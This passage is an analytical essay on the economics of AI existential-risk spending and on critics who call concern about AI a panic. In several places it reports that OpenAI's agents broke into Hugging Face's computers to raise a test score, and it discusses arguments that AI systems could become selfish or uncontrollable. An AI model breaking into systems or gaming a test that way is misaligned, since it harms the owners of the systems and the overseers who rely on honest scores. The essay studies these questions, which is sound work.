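- Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, or if a life is worth $5 million. It falls to 5.9 per cent if people can remove only a fifth of the risk. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 per cent.

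Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output a year, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. It is also zero in his main case if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

These results don't fit the expected-loss rule. American output is about $86,000 a head, so 15.8 per cent of it for ten years comes to about $136,000 a person. That spending lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The programme therefore costs four times what it is worth on Jones's valuation. He appears to count income in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which would make the benefit look ten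 times too large. If he used the same time unit for both, the best spending in his main case would be nothing. The $100,000 figure doesn't have this problem, but it is the most a person should pay for eliminating the whole 1 per cent risk.

Jones may still be right when he tells Gilson that the proper amount "is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The result depends on how much the money reduces the risk, which he had to guess. On his main assumptions, the first $100 billion would lower the risk by about 0.001 percentage points, roughly a third of what the programme needs to break even. Someone who thinks early safety research would work three times as well as he assumed should support the programme. Anyone defending or attacking safety spending needs evidence of how much it reduces risk, such as what earlier research has achieved for its cost.

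### What a life is worth, and whose lives count

Economists took the $10 million figure from decisions about small risks to individuals, and it may not suit extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, looked at what Americans pay to avoid a disaster of that kind. She estimates that $3 billion spent on tracking and deflecting asteroids lowered the chance of a devastating impact on the United States by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years, which implies a value of about $750,000 a life. Excluding impacts that would destroy only one city raises the value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official figure.

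At $750,000 a life, the $100 billion programme would have to remove 0.039 percentage points of risk instead of 0.003. But low spending on asteroids doesn't show that the lower value is correct, since governments may spend too little on them. Chevalier suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of the deaths would imply, or may have trouble judging small probabilities. She also notes that when one country deflects an asteroid, others benefit without paying. Each country therefore has a reason to spend less than the danger warrants, as it does with AI safety research.

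A price per death also leaves out catastrophes in which nobody dies. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power. Deciding how much to spend to stop a few people from using AI to rule everyone else permanently requires putting some value on freedom, and there is no official figure for that.

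The answer also depends on whose lives an analyst counts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 without it. Launching superintelligence at a risk *x* of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

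(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. Discounting matters as well. If people give future years 3 per cent less weight for each year they have to wait, the 97 per cent falls to about 44 per cent.

Bostrom presents this as a very simple model, then asks how long people should wait for safer methods. His answer is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow.

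The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, and that most people would refuse such a gamble whatever it did for their life expectancy. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Unlike a standard that only asks whether a risk is worth taking, his also considers who may take it on other people's behalf. His rule could justify stopping a company even if doing so did more harm than good. But delay also raises a problem of consent, since nobody would have asked the sick people who would die waiting for a cure.

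### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the loss is large enough, the expected-loss rule can justify almost any expense. Häggström quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom counted the people who might live in the far future. By that count, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At $10 million a life, a $100 billion programme would break even if it lowered the risk by one chance in a trillion. Nobody could show that a programme did less good than that, so nobody could ever call it excessive. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally.

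Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept part of this objection. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue for preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley say that one of the main longtermist arguments goes too far because it would require people now alive to accept extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments therefore can't use it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

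Counting only present lives limits spending. Jones found that the best amount to spend was zero in a third of his simulations, and correcting the apparent mistake about periods would make that result more common. The probabilities are also closer to everyday risks. One chance in 34,000 is about a quarter of an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year, and people spend money on road safety.

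Road engineers can count crashes before and after they rebuild a junction, but nobody can measure whether a research programme lowered the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. A programme might also raise the risk slightly, for instance if safety research helped companies build more powerful systems sooner. Supporters have to explain why the good effect is likely to be larger than the bad one, and they cannot do that by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

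### Precaution and harm that nobody can undo

People who favour precaution often say that irreversible harms need a stricter rule. The expected-loss rule can allow for irreversibility if waiting is one of the options. Suppose a company has built a model that has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and worth $100 billion, and a 10 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of harm. It could release the model now or study it for a year at a cost of $5 billion, and the study would certainly reveal any danger.

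- If nobody can undo the harm, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = $40 billion on average.
- Studying the model first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = $85 billion, because the company would not release a dangerous model.
- If the company could withdraw a dangerous model after only $20 billion of harm, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = $88 billion.

Waiting is the better choice only when nobody can undo the harm. Jones cites a similar result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. But waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. A year's pause in which nobody studied the model would cost $5 billion without reducing the danger.

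Some precautionary rules depart further from expected loss. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which in its strictest form means choosing the action whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. If plausible estimates of the risk run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a government following this rule would act as though 10 per cent were correct. That is reasonable for someone who would rather spend too much on prevention than risk everything. But the result then depends on which estimates count as plausible. Leaving out the highest ones gives a milder policy, so the original dispute about the size of the threat returns.

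Delay also has plausible bad outcomes. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and probably dying soon without it. If one country delays, a less careful one might build the technology first. Anyone who applies a precautionary rule only to the dangers of acting is assuming that waiting is safe.

### Worry without a price

The expected-loss rule applies to measures that cost something, but much of the reaction to AI is worry. Cornwell and Linders objected that fear and harm have no common scale, and the calculations here do not provide one. If 73 per cent of Americans tell a pollster they worry about AI companies, there is no cost to compare with a reduction in risk.

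An analyst can still judge whether the belief behind a worry fits the evidence. Nobody has adequate grounds for being certain that AI will kill everyone next year, whatever the true risk is. The analyst can also look at what the worry leads people to do, since giving up a career or no longer saving for old age does them real harm.

The feeling itself is harder to judge. Worry that leads to no action removes no risk, so under the expected-loss rule it would always be wasted. Yet few people would call a patient's fear excessive just because his illness has no cure. Garland's missing idea of a morally appropriate reaction would have to cover such cases, and cost-benefit analysis can't supply that idea.

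### A verdict that does not beg the question

A critic of a law, spending or a pause can say that the response is excessive if the risk it removes is below *x*, and separately explain why they think the risk removed is below *x*. Calculating *x* requires the cost of the response and the value of what people might lose, but no opinion about how dangerous AI is.

A critic of the delay might say: "A delay that costs $600 billion and leads to 100,000 deaths is excessive if it removes less than 0.047 percentage points of risk. I think it removes less, because developers abroad would use the time to catch up." An opponent worried about AI can answer that other countries have agreed to stop as well. She can also dispute the $600 billion, or argue that extinction is worse than 340 million separate deaths. If the critic instead claims that the total risk is below 0.047 per cent, he needs an argument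 for that figure, such as the difficulty of getting past every checkpoint.

A critic who can give *x* but no reason has made only half the case that the response is excessive. He has told people what they would have to believe for it to be excessive, and they can compare that with what they do believe.

People who complain of complacency can use the same form. A campaigner might say that refusing to fund the $100 billion programme is complacent if the programme would remove more than 0.003 percentage points of risk. She would then have to explain why she thinks it would remove that much. A long list of the dangers of AI would not be enough, because the programme could fail to reduce them even if they were all real.

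## Checking published claims that AI concern is a panic

Writers who call concern about AI a panic seldom say at what probability it would stop being one. Most of them make their case in an essay that mixes history and economics with remarks about the other side's motives. Four questions help a reader sort out such an essay:

1. Which reaction does the writer judge?
2. How large does the writer take the threat to be?
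3. What reason does the writer give for that size, apart from calling the concern a panic?
4. What standard says how much reaction a threat of that size warrants?

An essay can succeed without answering all of these questions. For example, a critic does not need to say how dangerous AI is to show that a bill would not work.

### Andreessen on machines that want nothing

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. Shin (2023) quoted him in *Fortune* as saying he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". Andreessen rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality, but he accepts a fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things.

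He treats a wide range of reactions as one panic, from newspaper stories about killer robots to proposals for bombing data centres. Congress had held hearings on AI by then but had passed no law to restrict it.

Part of the essay is circular. Andreessen says that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, that AI has now set one off, and that a moral panic is "by its very nature irrational". A reader who accepts this must conclude that the concern is irrational before hearing anything about AI. His history comes from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past scares that, like any such list, has a selection problem. But he also concedes that a panic can grow around a legitimate concern, and says that impugning people's motives isn't enough.

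His main argument is that the fear of killer AI is a category error. Animals compete and kill because billions of years of evolution shaped them to survive. AI is mathematics and code, so it is not alive, wants nothing, and can't decide to kill anyone. A reader can examine whether computers have such drives without any opinion about the risk, so the argument is not circular. It is a good answer to anyone who imagines a machine will come to hate people.

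But a machine can do harm without wanting anything. A heat-seeking missile is not alive, but it still follows an aircraft that turns. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers to improve a test score, whether or not they wanted the score in any human sense. Andreessen's premise about evolution is also open to question. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, argues that competition among AI systems may select for selfish behaviour much as evolution does. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes this as an example of extreme rhetoric, but it is an argument that bears directly on Andreessen's. Andreessen also begs the question when he adds that people control AI, since the dispute is about whether they would keep control.

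He also asks what would falsify the prediction of doom. Like Khlaaf's complaint about vague predictions, this demand is fair, and it applies equally to his own prediction that AI will not destroy the world.

On jobs, Andreessen argues that machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and firms hire people to make those things. If AI does the new work too, he says, the cycle would repeat until prices fell almost to nothing. But this doesn't show that anyone would still have a job. People without wages benefit from cheap goods only if they have some other income, and his argument gives no reason to expect land to become cheap.

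Andreessen comes closest to a standard of proportion when he says that stopping AI would take a world government that monitored every computer, and that this would leave no society worth protecting. Someone who fears AI could accept this, but it counts only against a total ban, because a pause at a few large companies would not require seizing home computers. Andreessen also raises an alarm of his own, calling Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all and urging the West to race ahead. His main evidence for the size of that risk is that the Chinese government is open about its aims.

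### Thierer on remedies worse than the danger

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, wrote in Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) that a "technopanic" about AI seemed to be growing faster than any he had covered in 31 years. He was responding specifically to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wanted governments to be ready to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. The speed doesn't show that the alarm was excessive, since alarm about a fast-growing danger should also grow fast.

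Two months later, Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, borrowed the term "threat inflation" from scholars of American foreign policy, who define it as creating concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". This is nearly the disproportionality criterion, and it has the same difficulty, because somebody has to supply the disinterested analysis. Thierer introduces the term with an easy case, critics who call a social media site an "existential" threat. The label is fair there, because nobody expects a website to cause human extinction. The term is harder to apply to superintelligence, because no analysis of that danger satisfies both sides.

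Most of Thierer's argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. He says many countries would refuse to join a ban while their rivals kept developing AI. Inspectors can track nuclear programmes, he argues, because uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses, but data and computing power are widely available and have many lawful uses. He also says precaution deprives people of new products, raises prices, and keeps them from learning by trial and error. He accepts some precautionary rules for killer robots and for pervasive police use of facial recognition.

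He wrote that people could do AI research at home on ordinary hardware, which made controls look hopeless. They still can, but this premise is weaker now because companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, which other governments can find and count. A government could still refuse to let inspectors in, so his doubt about agreement between countries is stronger than his doubt about tracking.

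Elsewhere Thierer does assume the size of the threat. Writing on Technology Liberation Front in September 2023, he accused policymakers of replacing a "hypothetic" existential risk from powerful AI with a "very real" one, authoritarian control over computing and science. Both risks were hypothetical, since no government controlled the world's computers. Comparing the two dangers requires an estimate of each, which these adjectives don't provide.

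The paper he wrote with Weiss-Blatt and colleagues defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. By that definition, a technopanic could be justified. The paper also lists signs of a panic mentality, such as quasi-religious language, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls. Like most of Goode's clues, these signs also fit a real emergency. The remaining sign, ignoring the drawbacks of one's own proposals, is more useful because it is a fault however large the danger is.

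### Harper on fatalism

Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, uses "panic" differently. He uses "extinction panic" to mean the conviction that humanity is beyond redemption and bound to destroy itself. Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College and studies the history of fears about human extinction, objects to this fatalism and says that people should worry without panicking.

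His example is the 1920s. In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a block of buildings. The biologist J.B.S. Haldane feared what people would do with the forces inside the atom. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots wiped out humanity. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons, and armies did not use gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. Despair in 1924 would have been a mistake, because people could still act to reduce the danger.

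Harper's argument is not circular, because he never concludes that the danger is small. He grants that some earlier fears had a solid basis, and Churchill and Haldane were roughly right about the atomic bomb. He wants governments to treat AI and other existential risks as urgent public priorities and to fund work on them. His remark that nearly every generation has expected to be the last is weaker evidence, since nobody would survive to record a correct prediction.

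His definition covers few of the people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky seems to fit, since he wrote in 2022 that survival was unattainable and that his institute would help humanity die with more dignity. But a year later even he asked governments to shut down the largest computing clusters. Coxon, who called for coordination among companies when he left Anthropic, does not fit at all. A critic who quotes Harper's headline against people like Coxon wrongly accuses them of despair.

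### Ball on framing and Lind on existing law

In his Prospect article about the "current panic" of September 2026, Philip Ball says that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He means that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology know best what it will do. This is a good point. An engineer who trains language models knows a great deal about them, but may know no more than a historian or a diplomat about how governments would respond to a dangerous one. Ball doesn't need to estimate the risk to say that Hubinger's job does not make his figure reliable.

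Ball's other points about framing are meant to make the threat look less credible. He says that artificial general intelligence, usually defined as the ability to do any cognitive task as well as an average person, is an arbitrary collection of skills, because its promoters leave out empathy. He contrasts it with the success of specialised systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He adds that few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. This may all be true, but a system doesn't need empathy or consciousness to break into computers. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, says that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it was competent and had the wrong goals, not because it had become conscious.

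Ball accepts that AI poses many dangers, including lost jobs, the power of the AI companies and possibly help for people who build biological weapons. He doubts only that AI will become powerful enough to displace or eliminate everyone. Because he doubts that this outcome is probable, he cannot entirely avoid estimates of how likely it is.

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, assesses a call for new law and argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He says "there is no 'one' AI". Doctors, banks and armies use it for different purposes, so he argues that the authorities that already oversee each field should oversee its use there. This is sensible for, say, software that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator knows more about X-rays than a new AI agency would.

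Calling existing law "adequate" relies on an unstated assumption about how much harm AI could do. Lind criticises a proposal for self-regulation on similar grounds, because most of its successful examples come from industries that could do the public relatively little harm. Courts mostly act after somebody has suffered a loss, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. People worried about AI also fear what a system might do before its developer releases it, as happened at Hugging Face.

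Lind cites agreement between two unlikely allies, President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. But in the post he quotes, Khan says the authorities "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", so she doesn't say existing laws are enough. The comparison in the headline will persuade only readers who already think the response to Covid was excessive.

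### Luccioni and LaCroix on an alarm from inside the industry

The computer scientist Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) that the panic about AI reverses Cohen's model. In the 1960s, editors and politicians condemned teenagers who had little power. With AI, the main people warning of catastrophe are the heads, chief scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who are warning about their own product.

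They explain this by what the companies gain. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, and therefore valuable. The same companies ask for huge investments, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build the product before China does. On this account, alarm complements hype, because the danger justifies spending on safer systems and the promised benefits justify everything else.

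People in the industry are on both sides of the argument. Executives have raised the alarm, including Sam Altman, who signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, while Andreessen, who invests in AI, ridicules the fear. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about superintelligence long before companies were selling chatbots. Even if every warning came from a chief executive, that would not settle whether the danger was real.

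Luccioni and LaCroix say that the panic targets a "fictional, hyper-capable" projection of commercial software. Calling the system fictional makes the argument circular, because it assumes that companies won't build one, which is what worried people dispute. Luccioni and LaCroix are right that superintelligence does not exist and may never exist, but its absence today does not make it unlikely.

Their other main argument is about the word "AI". They distinguish three ways in which it is indeterminate:

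- Reference: speakers use it for a chatbot, a data centre, a research field or an imagined superintelligence, often without noticing that they have changed the subject.
- Concept: nobody has agreed on the conditions that a thing must meet to count as AI.
- Ontology: the things people call AI may have no common nature.

Confusing different kinds of AI often helps AI companies. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix answer that the programs most useful for climate modelling are small predictive ones, whereas the new data centres and the electricity they use mainly serve large language models, which do little for the climate.

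The same confusion occurs in warnings, and a worried person should name the kind of system she fears. Once she has, she may still be right. "Poison" covers many unrelated substances, but someone who says there is poison in the well may turn out to mean arsenic. A claim about agents that run on large language models, have access to the internet and can write software is specific enough to discuss.

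Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they say that policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. They themselves report that the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began to do so as a result.

If, as the paper argues, the word "AI" doesn't refer to a single thing, it is also harder to speak of a single panic about it. The paper mentions students who boo speakers for praising AI, towns that halt the building of data centres, activists who threw balloons of acid at one in Amsterdam, and researchers who warn of extinction. It treats much of the anger about jobs, water and energy as justified. The label "panic" may therefore fit only some of these people, so each group has to be judged separately.

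One definition of a moral panic is outrage that "far exceeds objective harms". If only the harm done so far counts, every warning about a new kind of disaster is a panic until the disaster happens. An engineer's warning that a bridge is about to fall would also count as panic until the bridge fell.

Their best argument holds despite all these objections. After the break-in at Hugging Face, talk of "rogue" agents made a failure of OpenAI's security sound like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. A company whose careless test damages someone else's property is ordinarily held responsible. That is a good reason to distrust some alarming language, whatever the risk of extinction.

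They also claim that talk of extinction distracts from concrete harms, but much of their own evidence suggests otherwise. In the year when the warnings were loudest, San Francisco, New York State and Thailand halted the construction of data centres, and opposition to them became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American elections.

| Writer | Reaction judged | Size of threat assumed | Best independent reason | Standard | Circular step |
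|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Warnings, news stories, calls for bans | Extinction not a real risk; misuse real | Machines have no evolved drives | A total ban would destroy a free society | Panic is irrational by definition; people control AI |
| Thierer | The pause letter, plans for global control | Mostly left open | Countries would not obey a ban | Precaution has costs too | One risk is "very real", the other "hypothetic" |
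| Harper | Fatalism | Serious | Governments acted after the alarm of the 1920s | Worry should lead to action | None |
| Ball, in Prospect | Credulous coverage, political scrambling | Extinction doubtful; other harms real | Builders are not experts on social effects | Attention should go to present harms | Framing stands in for probability |
| Lind | Calls for comprehensive new law | Small enough for existing law | AI has different uses in different fields | Existing law, modified | Existing law is "adequate" |
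| Luccioni and LaCroix | Warnings of extinction, anger at "AI" in general | Extinction speculative; other harms real | "AI" names many different things | Harm done so far | The feared system is "fictional" |

### Explanations by motive

Most of these writers also explain why people raise the alarm. Andreessen borrows the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol, out of conviction, while bootleggers profited from it. He says some people who warn about AI are sincere, and others want rules that would protect them from competitors. He compares a third group to an apocalyptic cult. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues distinguish groups whose business is panic from companies that use panic as marketing. They note that the *New York Times* published a long profile of Anthropic's worried staff on the day the company launched a new chatbot in 2023.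 New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* makes a similar argument.

A person's motive for making a claim can't show that the claim is false, so the claim still has to be checked against the evidence. Cancer charities, for example, raise more money when people are afraid of cancer, and cancer is still dangerous.

A motive can, however, make someone's warning weaker evidence. Suppose a woman knows nothing about AI except what experts tell her, and puts the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent. If an expert who warns her is paid to do so, and would be 90 per cent likely to warn her whether or not the danger is real, she has learned nothing and should stay at 10 per cent. Suppose instead that he would lose his job for warning her, so he would do it only 5 per cent of the time when the danger isn't real, but still 90 per cent of the time when it is. She should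 then move to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67 per cent. Neither warning gives her a reason to go below 10 per cent.

Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the marketing explanation fits them badly. It is a better fit for a chief executive who is raising money. But a speaker's motive matters only when the listener has to take their word. If an expert gives an argument, the listener can check it, and the argument is no worse if the expert stands to gain from it. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* reports that the Center for AI Safety's main funder in 2022 was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation concerned with AI risk. That is a reason to check Hendrycks's argument about selfish systems, but it does not weaken the argument.

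Claims about motive also need evidence. If companies wanted rules in order to shut out smaller rivals, they should favour rules that burden small firms most. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which only the largest developers could afford. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves say that whether strict rules favour big companies depends on how officials design them.

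People who reassure the public also have motives. Andreessen ends his essay by saying that he and his firm, which makes money if AI companies do well, are "thrilled to back" AI engineers. A writer at Disconnect points out that the same firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. Andreessen says that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster panic is probably a bootlegger. By the same rule, someone with large investments in AI who reassures the public is probably a bootlegger too. His investments don't affect whether his economic argument about jobs is sound, but they are a reason to give less weight to his assurance that AI will save the world.

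*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter in an AI newsletter, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, while strongly disagreeing with them. It criticises organisations that survey the public to find whichever message turns people against AI. If a campaign chose a message because it tested well, that choice is poor evidence that the message is true, though the message may still be true.

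### Older anxieties

Other critics say that the fear of AI expresses an older fear. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the alarm to the fear of nuclear war, which films such as *Dr. Strangelove* kept alive, and to a loss of faith in democratic societies after the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and defeats in the Middle East. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* compares fears about AI with the seventeenth-century fear of witches, which many learned people shared. Harper thinks that extinction panics express an elite's worry about losing its privileges.

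People now think the fear of witches was foolish because there were no witches, so comparing concern about AI to it works only for readers who already think the danger from AI is imaginary. Nuclear weapons were real, and a fear inherited from the Cold War might be sensible.

Jock Young, one of the British sociologists who first wrote about moral panics, remarked that a panic may be out of proportion to its trigger but in proportion to the anxieties underneath. If *A* stands for those anxieties, Young's idea is that *R* = *kA* even though *R* > *kT*. This is kinder to the people who are worried, because it treats them as troubled by something real. But the analyst must then estimate *A* as well as *T*, and, as Rock objected, *A* is no easier to estimate.

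Timing is a rough check on the explanation. The events in the CSIS essay happened between 2001 and the early 2020s, but fear of AI became widespread only in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The anxieties may have made people more receptive, but the technology seems to have been the trigger. In the Politico poll, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which suggests that the fear did not come mainly from the disappointments of one political camp.

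### Calling the unworried complacent

In April 2023 Tegmark published an essay in *Time* arguing that "Don't Look Up" thinking about AI could doom humanity. The phrase comes from a 2021 film in which politicians and television presenters ignore an approaching comet. Tegmark asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He said people would rush to deflect it, but were responding to the danger from AI with denial, mockery and resignation.

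Tegmark's argument is not circular, because he cited a survey for the size of the threat, in which half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. The survey was a weak source, since only about 150 of the 4,271 people it contacted had answered the question. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* fairly criticised Tristan Harris, a campaigner against harmful technology, for using the same figure on those grounds. The latest AI Impacts survey produced almost the same result from about ten times as many answers, but its low response rate leaves the figure less solid than Tegmark's comparison with astronomers suggests.

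The asteroid he uses as his standard is an imperfect comparison for AI, because deflecting an asteroid costs little and deprives nobody of anything, whereas slowing AI might delay medicines. Even if both were equally likely to cause disaster, a person could want to deflect the asteroid and oppose a pause in AI without being in denial about either.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel went further. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote him as writing that "panic is necessary", because people can't deal with a danger to the whole species unless they get worked up and imagine the worst. He accepts that the reaction may exceed what a calm person would feel, but defends it as a means to an end. His general claim is too strong, because biologists halted risky experiments in 1974 without a public panic. Deliberate catastrophising also damages credibility, since listeners who learn that someone exaggerates to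 get results will discount everything he says, including the accurate part.

Cohen's *States of Denial* (2001) gives the accusation of denial a clearer meaning. Cohen was writing mostly about atrocities and suffering that people knew of and ignored, and he distinguished three kinds of denial:

- Literal denial: a person says that the thing did not happen or is not true.
- Interpretive denial: she accepts the facts but gives them a more harmless meaning, as when a government calls a massacre a security operation.
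- Implicatory denial: she accepts the facts and their meaning but not the moral or practical consequences, and does nothing.

An accusation of literal denial requires an established fact that the person denies. Someone who denies that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is in literal denial, because investigators have documented it. Someone who says AI will not kill everyone is making a forecast, and calling that denial assumes the forecast is wrong.

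Each side can accuse the other of interpretive denial, meaning that it chooses a description that makes the event easier to live with. A worried person may say that calling the break-in a badly configured test hides a loss of control. Luccioni and LaCroix may answer that calling the agents "rogue" hides a company's negligence. The way to settle this is to find out what happened in the test.

The accusation of implicatory denial needs the least evidence about AI, because the accuser can use the other person's own estimate of the threat. If an executive says that his product has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone but keeps building it as before, a critic can ask why without deciding whether 10 per cent is right. The executive may have an answer, such as the one Coxon reported from people at Anthropic, who expect someone less careful to build the technology if they don't. The critic can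 examine that reason too, since it depends on whether rivals would refuse to slow down, and in September 2026 Altman quickly promised to match one of Amodei's commitments.
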